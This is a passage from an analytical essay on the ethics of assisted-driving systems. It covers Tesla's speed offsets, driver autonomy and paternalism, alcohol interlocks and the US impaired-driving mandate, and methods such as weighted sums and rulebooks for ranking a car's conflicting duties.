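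Tesla's figures cover far more driving, nearly 2 billion miles in 2025, mostly in North America. Tesla reports 40 to 69 per cent fewer major collisions with the system on than when people drove Teslas themselves with the usual safety functions, depending on the type of road. But it concedes that the comparison doesn't control for traffic density, weather, time of day or the difficulty of the driving. Drivers may switch the system on when the road is easy and drive themselves when it isn't, so Tesla describes the results as associations, not estimates of the system's effect. ETSC's *Letter to Minister on FSD Supervised* says that independent research has found no safety benefit from this kind of assisted driving beyond the collision-avoidance functions that EU law already requires.

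One of Tesla's studies of speeding took 708 random samples from its European test cars. In each sample, Contextual Max Speed had raised the maximum, the car was exceeding the detected limit, and at least one other vehicle was travelling the same way. Excluding slow traffic left 680 samples. In 98 per cent of these, the Tesla was going no faster than the median speed of the vehicles around it. In the other 12, it was slightly faster than the median but never the fastest.

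Tesla concludes that the function corrects misread limits without excessive speeding, but the study can't establish this because it compares the car's speed with that of the traffic, not with the true limit. If the car read 50 correctly and everyone was doing 65, a Tesla doing 65 would count as a success. The result is also partly inevitable, since a car can't go faster than the one ahead in its lane for long without hitting it. Every sample includes other traffic, so the study doesn't cover empty residential streets.

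Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, has said that people will die if approval is delayed. He may be right if Tesla's collision figures reflect a real effect of the system, but that would be a reason to approve the system, not the offset. None of these figures compares the system with and without an offset. The November update makes such a comparison possible. Collisions in the Netherlands are probably too rare to give a quick answer, but RDW could ask Tesla how often the cars braked hard for pedestrians on 30 km/h streets before and after the cut.

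### Speed profiles in the United States

American drivers once had an offset too. Electrek reports that version 14 of the software, released in October 2025, replaced it with five driving profiles named Sloth, Chill, Standard, Hurry and Mad Max. Sloth drives below the limit, and the faster profiles exceed it by amounts that Tesla chooses. Electrek's writer liked the offset because nobody wants to drive at exactly 50 when traffic is moving at 60, and he complained that choosing a preset is not as good as choosing the number himself. Magid, in *Tesla’s FSD no longer lets drivers set their own speed*, also objects that drivers can no longer set a maximum.

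No American authority approves such software before drivers get it, so regulators can only act afterwards. Magid reports that federal regulators were looking into Mad Max, which reportedly drives at up to 85 mph while weaving between lanes. In its June 2026 letter, ETSC mentions two federal investigations then under way into the American version, one into cars running red lights and the other into failures to warn the driver.

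Tesla can't say that a driver chose to run a red light, because no setting lets a driver ask for it. Speeding in the Mad Max profile is less clear, because the driver asked for fast driving but Tesla decided how fast. Under the European setting, the driver at least picks the offset herself, so Tesla bears more responsibility for speeding under the American profiles.

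## How much should the driver's own choice count?

Tesla defended its speed offset by saying that the driver is in control, and several national authorities accepted a similar argument. Drivers who switch off lane keeping could argue the same. But "the driver's choice" covers several freedoms, and designers have much better reasons to protect some than others.

### Four kinds of driver autonomy

The traffic psychologist John Michon divided driving into three levels of control. At the strategic level, people decide whether to travel, where to go and by which route. At the tactical level they choose manoeuvres, such as overtaking, and at the operational level they turn the wheel and press the pedals. *Designing Driving Automation for Human Autonomy* (Santoni de Sio and Fossa, 2023) uses these levels to separate two kinds of autonomy. The strategic level involves the freedom to pursue a good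 life by travelling, and the lower two involve control over how the car gets there. A fully driverless car would take away that control, but it would extend the freedom to travel to people who can't drive.

Arguments about assisted driving often also involve the freedom to accept risks to oneself and the freedom not to be watched or corrected. Each intervention affects a different mix of these four freedoms.

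| Intervention | Where and why to go | Control of the car | Risk to oneself | Not being watched or corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | – | – | – | Affected |
| Steering correction or stiff pedal that yields | – | Briefly | – | Affected |
| Emergency braking | – | Briefly | Slightly | Affected |
| Speed limiter with no override | – | Affected | Affected | Affected |
| Camera that checks the driver's eyes | – | – | – | Affected |
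| Device that tests for alcohol before the car starts | Affected | Affected | Affected | Affected |

Only the alcohol test can cancel a journey. GenEth's scoring would not reflect this difference, because the Andersons scored every takeover −1 on autonomy, whether the car steered for a moment or held the driver to the speed limit for an hour.

Choosing a destination matters for its own sake, but moment-to-moment control matters less in itself, except to people who drive for pleasure. The better reason to let a driver overrule the car is that she often knows something its sensors have missed, such as a cyclist, or the fact that a sign is meant for another road. This reason is weak when she only wants to go faster, and it doesn't apply when she is asleep.

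### When is restraining a driver paternalistic?

John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that society may restrain an adult against his will only to prevent harm to others. Restraining him for his own good is what philosophers now call paternalism. By this principle, it isn't paternalistic for a car to hold its driver to 30 km/h outside a school, because the children bear much of the risk.

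The same device can have both kinds of reason behind it. Grill and Nihlén Fahlquist, in *Responsibility, Paternalism and Alcohol Interlocks*, distinguish three reasons for restraining drunk drivers:

1. It protects other people from injury.
2. It saves other people indirect costs, such as medical care for the driver.
3. It protects the driver.

The first reason is not paternalistic, the third is, and the second is disputed. An individualist can reply that society chose to pay for the driver's care and could bill him. Grill and Nihlén Fahlquist answer that most people want a society that treats anyone who is badly hurt, and conclude that the dispute depends on how far one accepts a welfare state.

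A driver rarely risks only herself. Someone speeding alone on an empty mountain road at three in the morning comes closest, but even she may meet another car round a bend, and if she crashes, an ambulance crew may have to work beside a dark road. If she has a passenger, her choice directly puts someone else at risk. An adult who accepted a lift didn't necessarily accept the speed and can't get out, and a child can't consent.

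The danger to rescuers shouldn't count for too much, because mountain walkers also sometimes need rescuing, and a principle that let society stop them walking for that reason would protect almost no freedom. But even ignoring rescuers, a driver's choice rarely affects only the driver, and a car can't reliably tell when it does, partly because its camera can't see round bends.

Most drivers who run off the road without involving another car didn't choose to leave it, so these cases are a smaller exception than they may seem. Mill argues that someone may pull back a man who is about to step onto a bridge he doesn't know is unsafe. This doesn't infringe the man's liberty, because "liberty consists in doing what one desires", and he doesn't desire to fall into the river. Philosophers call this soft paternalism, which interferes only with choices that are not really voluntary. Steering a dozing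 driver back into her lane is a clear example.

Hard paternalism overrides a voluntary choice. The American philosopher Joel Feinberg rejected it, and Grill (2010), in *Anti-paternalism and Invalidation of Reasons*, interprets his view as holding that a person's own good can never count as a reason for limiting her liberty. Grill finds this unreasonable, partly because it would sometimes require us to let people severely harm themselves without meaning to. Regulators seldom have to settle the question for speed or drunk driving, because the danger to others is a strong enough reason to act. As Grill and Nihlén Fahlquist point out, the other reasons for a policy still count even if one of them is paternalistic. But anyone who rejects the paternalistic reason must not count preventing the driver's own death among the policy's benefits.

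### Blame and meaningful human control

Another argument for the override is that drivers should be held responsible only for what they can control. It would be unfair to blame a driver for hitting a cyclist if she could not overpower the steering, just as it makes little sense to blame her for a speed that the car imposed. The maker can fairly give the driver both the override and the responsibility, or take both away from her.

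An override also does little for a driver who has no time to use it. Researchers have developed the idea of meaningful human control to describe what else she needs. The idea came out of debates about autonomous weapons, according to *Meaningful human control* (2021), and it has two conditions. The tracking condition requires a system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people involved. The tracing condition requires that the system's actions can be traced to at least one responsible human. *A Meaningful Human Control Perspective on User Perception* (2024) gives an example of tracking: if the driver wants to change lanes smoothly, the car should do so in a way that she finds smooth.

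George, Suryana and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, tested two ways of sharing the steering. In a simulator, 24 drivers aged 23 to 36 drove along a rural road at a fixed 50 km/h and had to overtake slower traffic. In each of eight drives, the software steered the car towards a motorcyclist without warning, and only the driver could prevent the crash.

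In one design, called haptic shared control, the driver and the software both applied force to the wheel all the time. In the other, called traded control, the software stopped steering when the driver applied more than 0.2 newton metres of torque, and began to take over again once her torque had stayed below that level for a second. The threshold is equivalent to about one newton of force at the rim of an ordinary wheel. European rules allow lane keeping systems to require up to fifty times that force to override them.

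With shared control, drivers reacted sooner, used less peak force and kept a larger safety margin, in seconds, from the motorcyclist. One explanation is that they never stopped steering, so they didn't have to take back control. The more a driver and the software pushed against each other, the less the driver felt that the car understood her. In written comments, drivers said that resistance from the wheel reduced their sense of control, while gentle guidance that matched their intentions helped.

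Contrary to the prediction, drivers who reacted more slowly felt more in control. A feeling of control is therefore a poor test of whether the driver could act in time. George and colleagues call their evidence preliminary because all the participants came from one university community and the two designs were deliberately simple.

### When the driver is asleep or drunk

The argument from responsibility depends on the driver being able to respond. A sleeping driver isn't making a choice that the car could respect, while a drunk driver is making one that the car shouldn't simply obey. A car that did so wouldn't respond to the reasons of everyone else on the road, or probably to his own sober wish to get home alive, so it would fail the tracking condition even though it did what he wanted. Taking away his control doesn't excuse him, because he is to blame for the earlier decision to drink without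 another way home, which he made when he still had a choice.

The system has to distinguish drunk drivers from sober ones, which is difficult because a drunk driver's push on the wheel can be just like a sober driver's. The US transport accident investigator's report on crashes involving Ford's partial automation (NTSB, 2026) lists both alcohol-impaired driving and the limitations of driver monitoring among the safety issues. According to NHTSA's *Advanced Impaired Driving Prevention Technology* (2026), a report to Congress, most driver-monitoring cameras check for drowsiness, inattention or sudden illness, not alcohol.

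Wrongly judging a driver to be impaired while the car is moving is dangerous. The Independent's *Federal law would stop the cars of drunk or impaired drivers* quotes an example from the congressman Thomas Massie, in which a mother swerves round a neighbour's pet in a snowstorm and her car classifies her as impaired and shuts down. Even when the driver is impaired, stopping in a traffic lane may have what NHTSA calls "significant unintended consequences". It is much safer to test drivers before the journey starts, because a car that won't start strands them but doesn't leave them stopped in traffic.

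### Alcohol interlocks

An alcohol interlock measures alcohol in the driver's breath and keeps the engine off if the level is too high. Courts in several countries already impose interlocks on offenders. Sweden's government wanted them in every new car by 2012, but the next government dropped the commitment. Grill and Nihlén Fahlquist tentatively supported the plan while the debate was still going on.

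They take seriously the objection that an interlock moves responsibility from drivers to designers. In reply, they distinguish blame for past accidents from responsibility for preventing future ones. Responsibility isn't a fixed quantity, so giving designers a duty to prevent drunk driving doesn't reduce the driver's duty to stay sober, just as having police doesn't make burglars less guilty. They accept that safety devices can make people careless, as has happened with pilots, but think this happens with devices that work throughout the journey. An interlock does nothing after the car starts, so it gives the driver no reason to pay less attention.

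The philosopher Douglas Husak raised a different objection, that drunk driving isn't dangerous enough to be a serious offence. He put the chance of being killed on a five-mile drive at one in ten million, so even ten times that risk is small. Grill and Nihlén Fahlquist accept that this makes prison hard to justify for a typical offender. But many small risks add up to many deaths, and an interlock prevents them without punishing anyone, so Husak's argument supports their case for interlocks more than it weakens it.

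Another argument for the alcohol interlock is that the alternative, a roadside breath test by police, is more intrusive than blowing into a tube in your own car. Roadside tests are less of a burden overall only because police do them rarely, which also makes them less effective. This argument seems right for drunk drivers, who lose only the freedom to drive drunk, but it is less convincing for people who never drink, who would have to take thousands of tests to prove they are sober.

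The weak point of the Swedish plan was its cost, which an official commission estimated at 14 billion kronor a year. About a third of that was for inconvenience, such as waiting for the device to warm up. The commission put the damage from drunk driving at 1.5 billion kronor in material costs and 5.5 billion in human costs, so interlocks would have cost twice as much as they saved even if they had prevented all of it. Sweden's road authority expected the devices to become cheaper, and the philosophers support the plan only if they do.

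One proposal is an emergency override that records each use, with prosecution for misuse. The device need not record failed attempts to start the car, because they harm nobody.

### The American mandate

In 2021 the US Congress ordered NHTSA to require technology in new cars that detects impaired drivers and prevents or limits their driving. The technology must be passive, so drivers won't have to blow into anything. A final rule was due in November 2024, with a possible extension of up to three years. NHTSA asked for public comments in January 2024 and received more than 3,000, but had still not proposed a rule by late October 2026, according to The Blaze's *KILL-SWITCH UPDATE* (2026).

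The House of Representatives voted 268 to 164 in January 2026 against removing the programme's funding, and a repeal bill is in committee. Opponents call the technology a government "kill switch". Mondaq's *The Government Mandated “Kill Switch” Coming To A Vehicle Near You* (2026), a legal commentary, explains that no official could switch off a car remotely, because software in the car would decide. It considers privacy the more serious problem. A camera or sensor would collect data on the driver's body and behaviour on every trip, and the law doesn't say who may keep the data or whether insurers and police may see it.

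NHTSA's main reason for the delay is accuracy. In February 2026 it said that no production car could passively detect whether a driver was over the legal alcohol limit. It added that even a detector that was right 99.9 per cent of the time could make "millions to tens of millions" of errors a year.

The number would be even larger based on NHTSA figures. Americans make about 227 billion driving trips a year, and about 127 million, or one in 1,800, involve a drunk driver. If the detector is equally accurate for drunk and sober drivers, it would stop nearly all the drunk drivers but also block 227 million sober trips, or one in 1,000, so nearly two-thirds of the trips it blocked would be sober. Carmakers have asked regulators to consider an error rate of one in 10,000 sober trips, which would still block about 62,000 sober trips a day.

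Those wrongly blocked trips have to be weighed against a large benefit. Crashes with a drunk driver killed 12,429 people in 2023, and NHTSA values the deaths attributable to alcohol at $165 billion, or about $730 for each of the 227 million wrongly blocked trips. Before counting the cost of the equipment, a detector that prevented all the deaths attributable to alcohol would be worthwhile if being wrongly blocked cost the driver less than $730 on average. Most people would lose much less than that by waiting ten minutes or calling a taxi. A strict anti-paternalist would not count the deaths of drunk drivers themselves, but if those made up half the value, the limit would still be about $365.

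But an average doesn't show the worst cases, such as someone stranded on a cold night or trying to reach a hospital. The recorded override that Grill and Nihlén Fahlquist suggest would help these people, and so would a quick second test. A mandate with both could be defensible even if the technology were well short of perfectly accurate, but NHTSA knows of none that comes close to even 99.9 per cent accuracy.

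### Defaults, resets and consent

Most drivers will never face an interlock, but smaller decisions about what is on when the car starts and how hard it is to turn off affect all of them. Drivers who don't think about a setting get the default, so designers can't avoid choosing for them. Where a system protects people outside the car, "on" is the natural default, because those people can't change the settings.

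Resetting the system at each start keeps a driver who turns it off once in frustration from going years without protection. But it also treats a considered decision like an impulsive one. A driver whose lane keeping misreads the same narrow road every day has to turn it off every day. Passingham reports in *Is technology ruining new cars?*, a 2025 article for the British consumer group Which?, that in many cars she can't turn off ordinary lane keeping without losing the emergency function too. That is bad design on any view of autonomy, because she may want to keep the emergency function.

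How hard a system is to switch off also affects whether drivers leave it on. IIHS's *Fewer drivers are opting out of lane departure prevention* (2024) reports that drivers left lane systems on more often when the control was in a menu than when it was a button. Putting the control in a menu is fair if it stops drivers from switching the system off carelessly, but a driver who needs it urgently shouldn't have to search a touchscreen at 100 km/h. The system should therefore be easy to override momentarily, even if it is harder to switch off.

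The buyer's consent is a weak reason for making the system strict, because the buyer often isn't the driver. Ford's MyKey and Volvo's Care Key, for example, let an owner set a top speed before lending the car (Rzeczpospolita, *Elektroniczny stróż prędkości. Żeby ratował życie, musi zdobyć zaufanie*, 2026). The borrower can refuse the car but can't change the limit while driving.

Sometimes, however, a driver's earlier consent should outweigh what she wants now. Someone who chooses an alcohol interlock while sober does so to stop herself from driving drunk, and letting her cancel it when drunk would defeat her plan. The same doesn't hold for a speed limiter, because a driver who wants to override it may be impatient, but she may also need to speed up to avoid an oncoming car.

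### What drivers switch off

IIHS checked the settings of nearly 2,400 cars that owners had brought to dealers around Washington, D.C., for servicing. Passingham reports a survey of 1,584 British car owners, and ETSC's *HGV safety systems frequently deactivated by drivers, according to German survey* (2026) covers more than 500 lorry drivers.

| Function | US cars with it off | British owners who turn it off at least sometimes | German lorry drivers who turn it off |
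|---|---|---|---|
| Speed assistance | 29% (visual alert), 86% (audible alert) | 46% | 16% |
| Lane keeping | 13% | 42% | 56% |
| Emergency braking | 4% (or collision warning) | 34% | 5% |

The American figures are much lower partly because they come from checks on a single day. The British survey counts a driver who turns a function off for one trip in ten, but a check like the IIHS's would usually miss that driver. Many American cars also don't let drivers disable emergency braking. Lorry drivers may mind speed assistance less because heavy lorries in Europe already have fixed speed limiters.

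Drivers commonly complain that the systems annoy them or that they don't trust them. Some 53 per cent of the German drivers found the warnings, errors and interventions annoying or distracting, and 32 per cent had received no instruction in using the systems. Half of the British owners who turned off lane keeping called it dangerous, annoying or distracting, according to a Which? press release, but most who turned off speed assistance said they didn't need it. In an Australian survey of more than 500 drivers, reported in Collision Repair Mag's *Safety Switch*, a fifth had disabled at least one system, and 41 per cent of those didn't trust it to work correctly.

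A single false activation can be enough to make a driver want to switch the system off. Passingham interviewed a 75-year-old woman whose car displayed a limit of 80 mph in a 30 mph zone and turned the wheel as she steered round parked cars, which terrified her. But none of these studies counted the false activations in each car and then checked whether its driver switched the system off. The evidence for a link comes from the reasons drivers give, and some may say they don't trust the system because that sounds more respectable than saying they like to speed.

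Better design seems to help. IIHS found lane systems switched on in 87 per cent of cars in its 2024 study, up from 51 per cent eight years earlier. In that time makers had replaced many beeps with vibrations, and the two that kept audible alerts had much lower rates of use. An engineer at Thatcham Research told Passingham that early intervention makes a car more insurable but also more annoying. Passingham thinks a car can be insurable without being annoying, and gives the example of expensive models such as the BMW i5, which have many sensors and have been trained extensively on real roads. The engineer also found lane keeping much improved in forthcoming models he had tested, even from some makers new to the market.

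### A mild system left on or a strict one switched off

The protection a system gives is roughly its effect when on, multiplied by the share of driving done with it on. In the American cars, visual speed alerts were on about five times as often as audible ones, so an audible alert would have to be about five times as effective to do as much good. It might be that effective, since IIHS warns that drivers easily miss a visual alert.

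The earlier estimates for speed limiters allow another rough comparison. A strict limiter that cuts deaths by 25 per cent does better than one that drivers can override, which cuts them by 20 per cent, only if drivers leave the strict one on for more than 80 per cent of their driving. If the strict one cuts deaths by 50 per cent, they need to leave it on for more than 40 per cent.

These sums assume that the people who switch the system off are typical drivers. Suppose instead that a tenth of drivers cause half the deaths from speeding, and that they are the ones who switch it off. The system would then be on in 90 per cent of cars but lose half its benefit. Making it milder might not persuade these drivers to leave it on, because they dislike being slowed down. This is another reason for courts to impose strict limiters on repeat offenders, while everyone else has a version they can tolerate.

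Surveys also suggest that drivers will tolerate more than beeps. IIHS's *Most drivers would be OK with anti-speeding tech in vehicles, survey shows* (2024) reports that, of 1,802 Americans surveyed, more than 60 per cent said they would accept a warning when they exceeded the limit, and about half said they would accept a stiffer accelerator pedal or automatic speed limiting. People who approve of a device in a survey may feel differently after it has misread signs for a month, so a trial that recorded drivers' speeds and whether they switched the device off would be better evidence.

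Emergency braking can be stricter because it rarely acts and the driver almost never wants the crash it prevents. Speed and lane assistance act much more often, and are wrong more often. For speeding, IIHS suggests starting with a visual alert and adding sound or vibration only if the driver doesn't slow down. It also suggests setting the alert threshold as a percentage of the limit. A fixed margin of 10 mph is 14 per cent over a 70 mph limit but 40 per cent over a 25 mph limit, where pedestrians are more likely.

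## How can the duties be ranked against one another?

An assisted driving system needs a rule for when the other four duties override the driver's choice, and for what to do when those four conflict. GenEth's clauses left six of the ten pairs of duties tied. Two simpler methods nearly always give an answer, and both fit the ethicists' verdicts on the same six cases.

A weighted sum multiplies each duty differential by a weight and adds the results. If the total is positive, the first action is better. For example, the weights could be 5 for harm, 4 for collisions, 2 for lane keeping, and 1 each for the speed limit and the driver's autonomy.

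Under a strict ordering of the duties, the system chooses between two actions using only the highest-ranked duty on which they differ. One possible order, from highest to lowest, is harm, collisions, lane keeping, speed limit and autonomy.

| Case | Ethicists' choice | Weighted sum | Duty that decides the strict ordering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Moving round an object | Leave alone | 2 | Autonomy |
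| 2. Weaving on an empty road | Take control | 2 | Lane keeping |
| 3. Speeding to hospital | Leave alone | 10 | Harm |
| 4. Braking for a hay bale | Take control | 22 | Harm |
| 5. Far over the limit | Take control | 2 | Speed limit |
| 6. About to hit a person | Take control | 8 | Harm |

In the hospital case, for example, the total is 2 for autonomy, plus 10 for harm, minus 2 for the speed limit. All six totals are positive, and the deciding duty always favours the action the ethicists chose.

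Many other weights and orders fit the six cases equally well. If autonomy has a weight of 1, lane keeping and harm must each weigh more than 1, and the speed limit must weigh more than 0.5 but less than harm's weight plus 1. The weight for collisions can be zero. Of the 120 possible orders, 15 fit the cases, and five of those put lane keeping above harm, so a car that followed one of those five would stay in its lane even if that meant running a person over. Six cases are too few to choose between the methods, so comparing their results on new cases is more useful.

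### A driver slightly over the limit

Suppose a driver is doing 53 km/h where the limit is 50. Anderson and Anderson don't give scores for mild speeding. If taking control is 1 point better on the speed limit and 2 points worse on autonomy, its weighted total is 1 − 2 = −1, so the car leaves her alone. Under the strict ordering, the car takes over, because the speed limit ranks above autonomy. GenEth's clauses produce a tie. (With a difference of 2 points on the speed limit, as in the earlier example, the weighted sum would tie and GenEth's clauses would have the car take over.)

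The weighted sum can also give the opposite answer. Any weight above 2 for the speed limit makes the car take over, and a weight of 3 still fits all six cases. A strict ordering can't adapt like this, because mild and gross speeding involve the same two duties and differ only in degree, which has no effect on the ordering. Any order that has the car take over from a driver far over the limit also has it take over from one doing 53. It seems right to restrain gross speeding and tolerate 3 km/h over the limit, but no strict ordering of these five duties can do both.

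### The proof that weights don't work

The Andersons cite *MedEthEx* (2006), their paper on a program that advises health care workers, for the proof that led them to reject weights. In *An Approach to Computing Ethics* (2006), Anderson, Anderson and Armen report testing that program on a type of dilemma with 18 possible combinations of three duties. The program needed only four training cases to learn a principle that covered the rest.

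Whether any weights fit depends on the cases and how people score them, so a proof about medical dilemmas doesn't carry over to driving. The weights above fit every driving case the Andersons scored.

To prove that no weights fit, one has to find cases that require contradictory weights. Suppose a patient refuses treatment, and a nurse can accept this or try again to change his mind. Trying again loses 2 points on autonomy if he is confused and 3 if he has thought it through. Suppose ethicists want her to try again with a confused patient to prevent even 1 point of harm, but to accept a considered refusal even if it leads to 2 points of harm. The first judgment requires harm's weight to be more than twice autonomy's, and the second requires it to be less than one and a half times autonomy's, so no weights satisfy both.

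The contradiction disappears if overruling a considered refusal loses 5 points instead of 3. Harm can then be weighted 2.2 times as heavily as autonomy. So this kind of impossibility proof rules out weights only for one way of scoring, and GenEth lets the user widen a scale when cases conflict. The Andersons also avoid weights because a developer can trace a clause back to the cases behind it, which is a more persuasive reason.

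### Large losses and trivial gains

Both methods go wrong in ways that the six cases don't reveal.

| New case | Weighted sum | Strict ordering | GenEth |
|---|---|---|---|
| The driver is slightly over the limit | Leave alone | Take over | Tie |
| A person is in the road and the next lane is clear | Swerve | Swerve | Tie |
| A person is in the road and the car can swerve only into empty parked cars | Hit the person | Swerve | Tie |
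| Hard braking would bruise a passenger but prevent a costly scrape along empty parked cars | Brake hard | Accept the scrape | Tie |

In the third case, staying in lane is 4 points better on collisions, 2 better on lane keeping and 2 better on autonomy, because the driver has frozen and isn't steering. It is 4 points worse on harm. The weighted total for staying is 16 + 4 + 2 − 20 = 2, so the car stays in lane and hits the person. The three lesser duties together outweigh the harm to the person, though none of them would alone.

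Raising harm's weight from 5 to 6 corrects this case, but other combinations of lower duties could still outweigh a higher one. Only much larger gaps between the weights rule that out. With weights of 225, 45, 15, 3 and 1, and scores within the range found in GenEth's six cases, each duty outweighs all the duties below it combined, so the weighted sum always agrees with the strict ordering. The designer's choice of weights therefore determines how closely the system follows a strict ordering.

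The strict ordering fails in the last case. Hard braking scores 4 points better on collisions and 1 point worse on harm. Because harm ranks above collisions, the car does not brake hard, and it damages a row of parked cars to spare a passenger a bruise.

Measuring harm more precisely makes this problem worse. GenEth's scores are small whole numbers, so two actions often tie on harm, and the choice then depends on the lower duties. If the software used an exact estimate of risk instead, two actions would almost never tie. Driving at 49 km/h is slightly less dangerous than driving at 50, and 48 is slightly safer still. If harm ranked first, the car would keep slowing down, and the lower duties would almost never affect its choice.

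### Thresholds

An obvious fix is to ignore small differences. The speed limit could outrank autonomy only when the options differ by at least 2 points on the speed limit. The car would then restrain the driver who is far over the limit but not the one doing 53. If a harm difference of 1 point were also too small to count, the car in the last case would brake hard.

Thresholds can make the ranking go round in a circle, though. Suppose the car has three plans, and harm differences below 1 point don't count:

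| Plan | Harm caused | Respect for the driver's choice |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.6 | 1 |
| C | 1.2 | 2 |

B beats A because the difference in harm is too small to count and B respects the driver's choice more. C beats B for the same reason. But A beats C because C causes 1.2 points more harm, which is enough to count, so whichever plan the car chooses, another is better.

The circle disappears if the threshold applies to each plan separately instead of to the difference between two plans. For example, every plan with a harm below 1 could count as harmless. A and B are then both harmless and C is not, so B is the best plan. But a plan with a harm of 0.99 then counts as harmless while one with 1.01 doesn't, although nobody could tell them apart in practice. Sensor noise could push the estimate across that line several times a second, so the software would need a way to stop the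 car from repeatedly switching between plans.

### Constraints with costs

A duty can also be treated as a constraint, a limit that every plan must meet. The software discards every plan that breaks a constraint and picks the one with the lowest penalty from the rest. For example, the Stanford controller that drove round an obstacle treated avoiding collisions as a constraint and penalized lane departures.

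A constraint that forbids collisions prevents the worst result of the weighted sum, in which fewer lane departures or less delay could outweigh a collision. Within the constraints, the software can still trade small things off against each other. But if every plan breaks a constraint, such as when a pedestrian steps out too close for the car to miss him, the software has no permitted plan when the choice matters most.

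Engineers often deal with this by adding a slack variable, which lets a plan exceed the limit but adds a very large penalty for each unit of excess. The constraint then becomes a heavily weighted penalty, and someone has to choose the weight. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2021), in *Algorithmic Ethics*, object that it is generally impossible to say in ordinary terms what a given choice of penalties and constraints entails, such as how the car's behaviour changes when a weight is lowered. This is a bit too strong, since engineers can run a controller through thousands of simulated situations and see what changes. But a regulator can learn very little from the weight itself, and a simulation covers only the situations that someone thought of.

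### Rulebooks

Engineers at the self-driving car company nuTonomy developed a method that avoids the problem of having no permitted plan. Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019), in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, have no concept of an impossible situation. If every outcome is terrible, the car still has to choose the least terrible one, so every rule must measure how badly an outcome breaks it. Their definitions are as follows:

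- A realization is one way events could unfold, including the movements of everyone else on the road.
- A rule is a function that gives each realization a number, which is 0 if the realization complies fully and higher the worse the violation.
- A rulebook is a finite set of rules with priorities between them. Some rules may share a rank, and others may have no priority over each other at all.
- One realization is at least as good as another if, for every rule that it violates more, some higher-priority rule exists that it violates less.

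If the rulebook puts all its rules in a single line of priority, this is the strict ordering again.

The choice of function already involves a judgment about what matters. Censi and colleagues suggest scoring violations of a 45 km/h limit by the time spent above it, or by that time multiplied by the largest excess. Suppose one plan spends ten seconds at 47 km/h and another spends two seconds at 60. The second plan is better if only time counts (2 against 10), but the first is better if the excess is included (20 against 30).

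In their example of a partly ordered rulebook, there is an obstacle in the lane and the car can take four paths. Path *a* stops behind the obstacle, *b* squeezes past inside the lane, and *c* and *d* cross the lane boundary and leave plenty of room.

| Path | Blocked | Crosses the lane boundary | Too close to the obstacle | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | 1 | 0 | 1 | Shortest |
| *b* | 0 | 0 | 1 | Second shortest |
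| *c* | 0 | 1 | 0 | Second longest |
| *d* | 0 | 1 | 0 | Longest |

Getting past the obstacle has the highest priority, and path length has the lowest. Lane keeping and clearance lie between them, with no priority over each other. All three other paths rank above *a*, and *c* ranks above *d* because it is shorter. The rulebook doesn't rank *b* against *c*, because *b* violates clearance more, *c* violates lane keeping more, and no higher rule distinguishes them. The order becomes *c*, *d*, *b*, *a* if the designer puts clearance above lane keeping, and *b*, *c*, *d*, *a* if the designer puts lane keeping first.

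Censi and colleagues ran their planner with a stationary vehicle in the lane. When lane keeping ranked above clearance, the planned path stayed in the lane but passed too close to the vehicle, and when clearance ranked first, the path crossed the lane boundary. If the obstacle is a cyclist, clearance should plainly rank above lane keeping.

Two unranked rules in a rulebook resemble a tie in GenEth but are much easier to manage, because the designer can see which priority is missing and add it. The rulebook's ranking also stays transitive when the car has three or more options, unlike GenEth's.

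Censi and colleagues prove that a designer can refine a rulebook in three ways without reversing any preference it already contains. She can add a missing priority between rules, add a new rule below all the others, or merge rules of equal rank into one, for instance with a weighted sum. A rulebook can therefore put ranks in strict order and still use weights to trade off rules within a rank.

A designer could rank harm first, collisions second, and a single rule combining lane keeping, the speed limit and autonomy, with weights of 2, 1 and 1, third. This ranking fits all six of GenEth's cases. Under it, the car would not interfere with the driver doing 53, and it would swerve into the parked cars to spare a person. It would still take the costly scrape to prevent a bruise, but the designer could address this by splitting harm into two rules, with serious injury at the top and minor injury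 weighed against damage to property.

The method does not determine which rule should have priority, and in one of nuTonomy's own examples the ranking changed which vehicle the car hit. The engineers made the planner register two vehicles suddenly appearing 12 metres ahead, one coming the wrong way in the car's own lane and the other in the opposite lane. The car was doing 9.5 metres per second (34 km/h) and could not stop in time. When the rulebook treated all collisions alike, the car swerved into the vehicle in the opposite lane, because the longer path gave it more room to slow down. When avoiding collisions that would be the car's own fault had a higher priority, it stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle coming the wrong way.

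Under the second rulebook, the car accepts a faster impact to avoid blame. This has some merit, since the driver in the opposite lane had done nothing wrong. But if avoiding fault always came first, the car would accept a fatal crash that was someone else's fault to avoid being at fault for a scratch. Fault should rank below serious injury, or at most settle cases where the injuries would be about equal.

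In 2019, nuTonomy's driverless cars used about 15 rules. Censi and colleagues estimated that covering all the rules in Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, arranged in about a dozen ranks and including one against scaring farm animals. An assisted driving system needs fewer because the driver can handle some situations, such as passing farm animals.

### Replacing the duties with risk

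A rulebook ranks outcomes, but the software has to choose using only predictions. Censi and colleagues suggest measuring harm by the energy that a collision transfers to human bodies. For most plans, this energy is zero if everything goes as predicted, so the lower-ranked rules can affect the choice. But if the software averages over everything that might happen, the energy is almost never exactly zero, and the harm rule again overrides the others.

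Some researchers therefore work with risk from the start:

risk = probability of a collision × severity of the harm

In 2023 Maximilian Geisslinger, Franziska Poszler and Markus Lienkamp published a planner that scores paths in this way. *Learning to Drive Ethically* (Li and Okhrin, 2025) lists its principles: reduce the total risk, protect whoever is worst off, treat people equally, consider who is responsible for the risk, and limit the risk to any one person. The planner combines these with weights. Lando Kirchmair and Norbert Paulo published a critique, also in 2023. *Assessing the Alignment of Automated Vehicle Decisions with Human Reasons* (Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues, 2025) reports that they fault such planners for not making clear how their designers selected the principles or how they resolve conflicts between them. That complaint seems fair, because the planner weights principles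 instead of duties, and someone still has to choose the weights.

Li and Okhrin took over the harm formula from that planner. Harm rises from near 0 to near 1 along an S-shaped curve as the collision changes a person's speed more. For road user A in a collision with B, this change is

Δv = (mass of B ÷ combined mass) × relative speed

When a 1,500 kg car hits a standing 75 kg pedestrian at 50 km/h, the pedestrian's speed changes by about 48 km/h and the car's by about 2 km/h. The formula therefore assigns nearly all the harm to the pedestrian without a separate rule to protect pedestrians.

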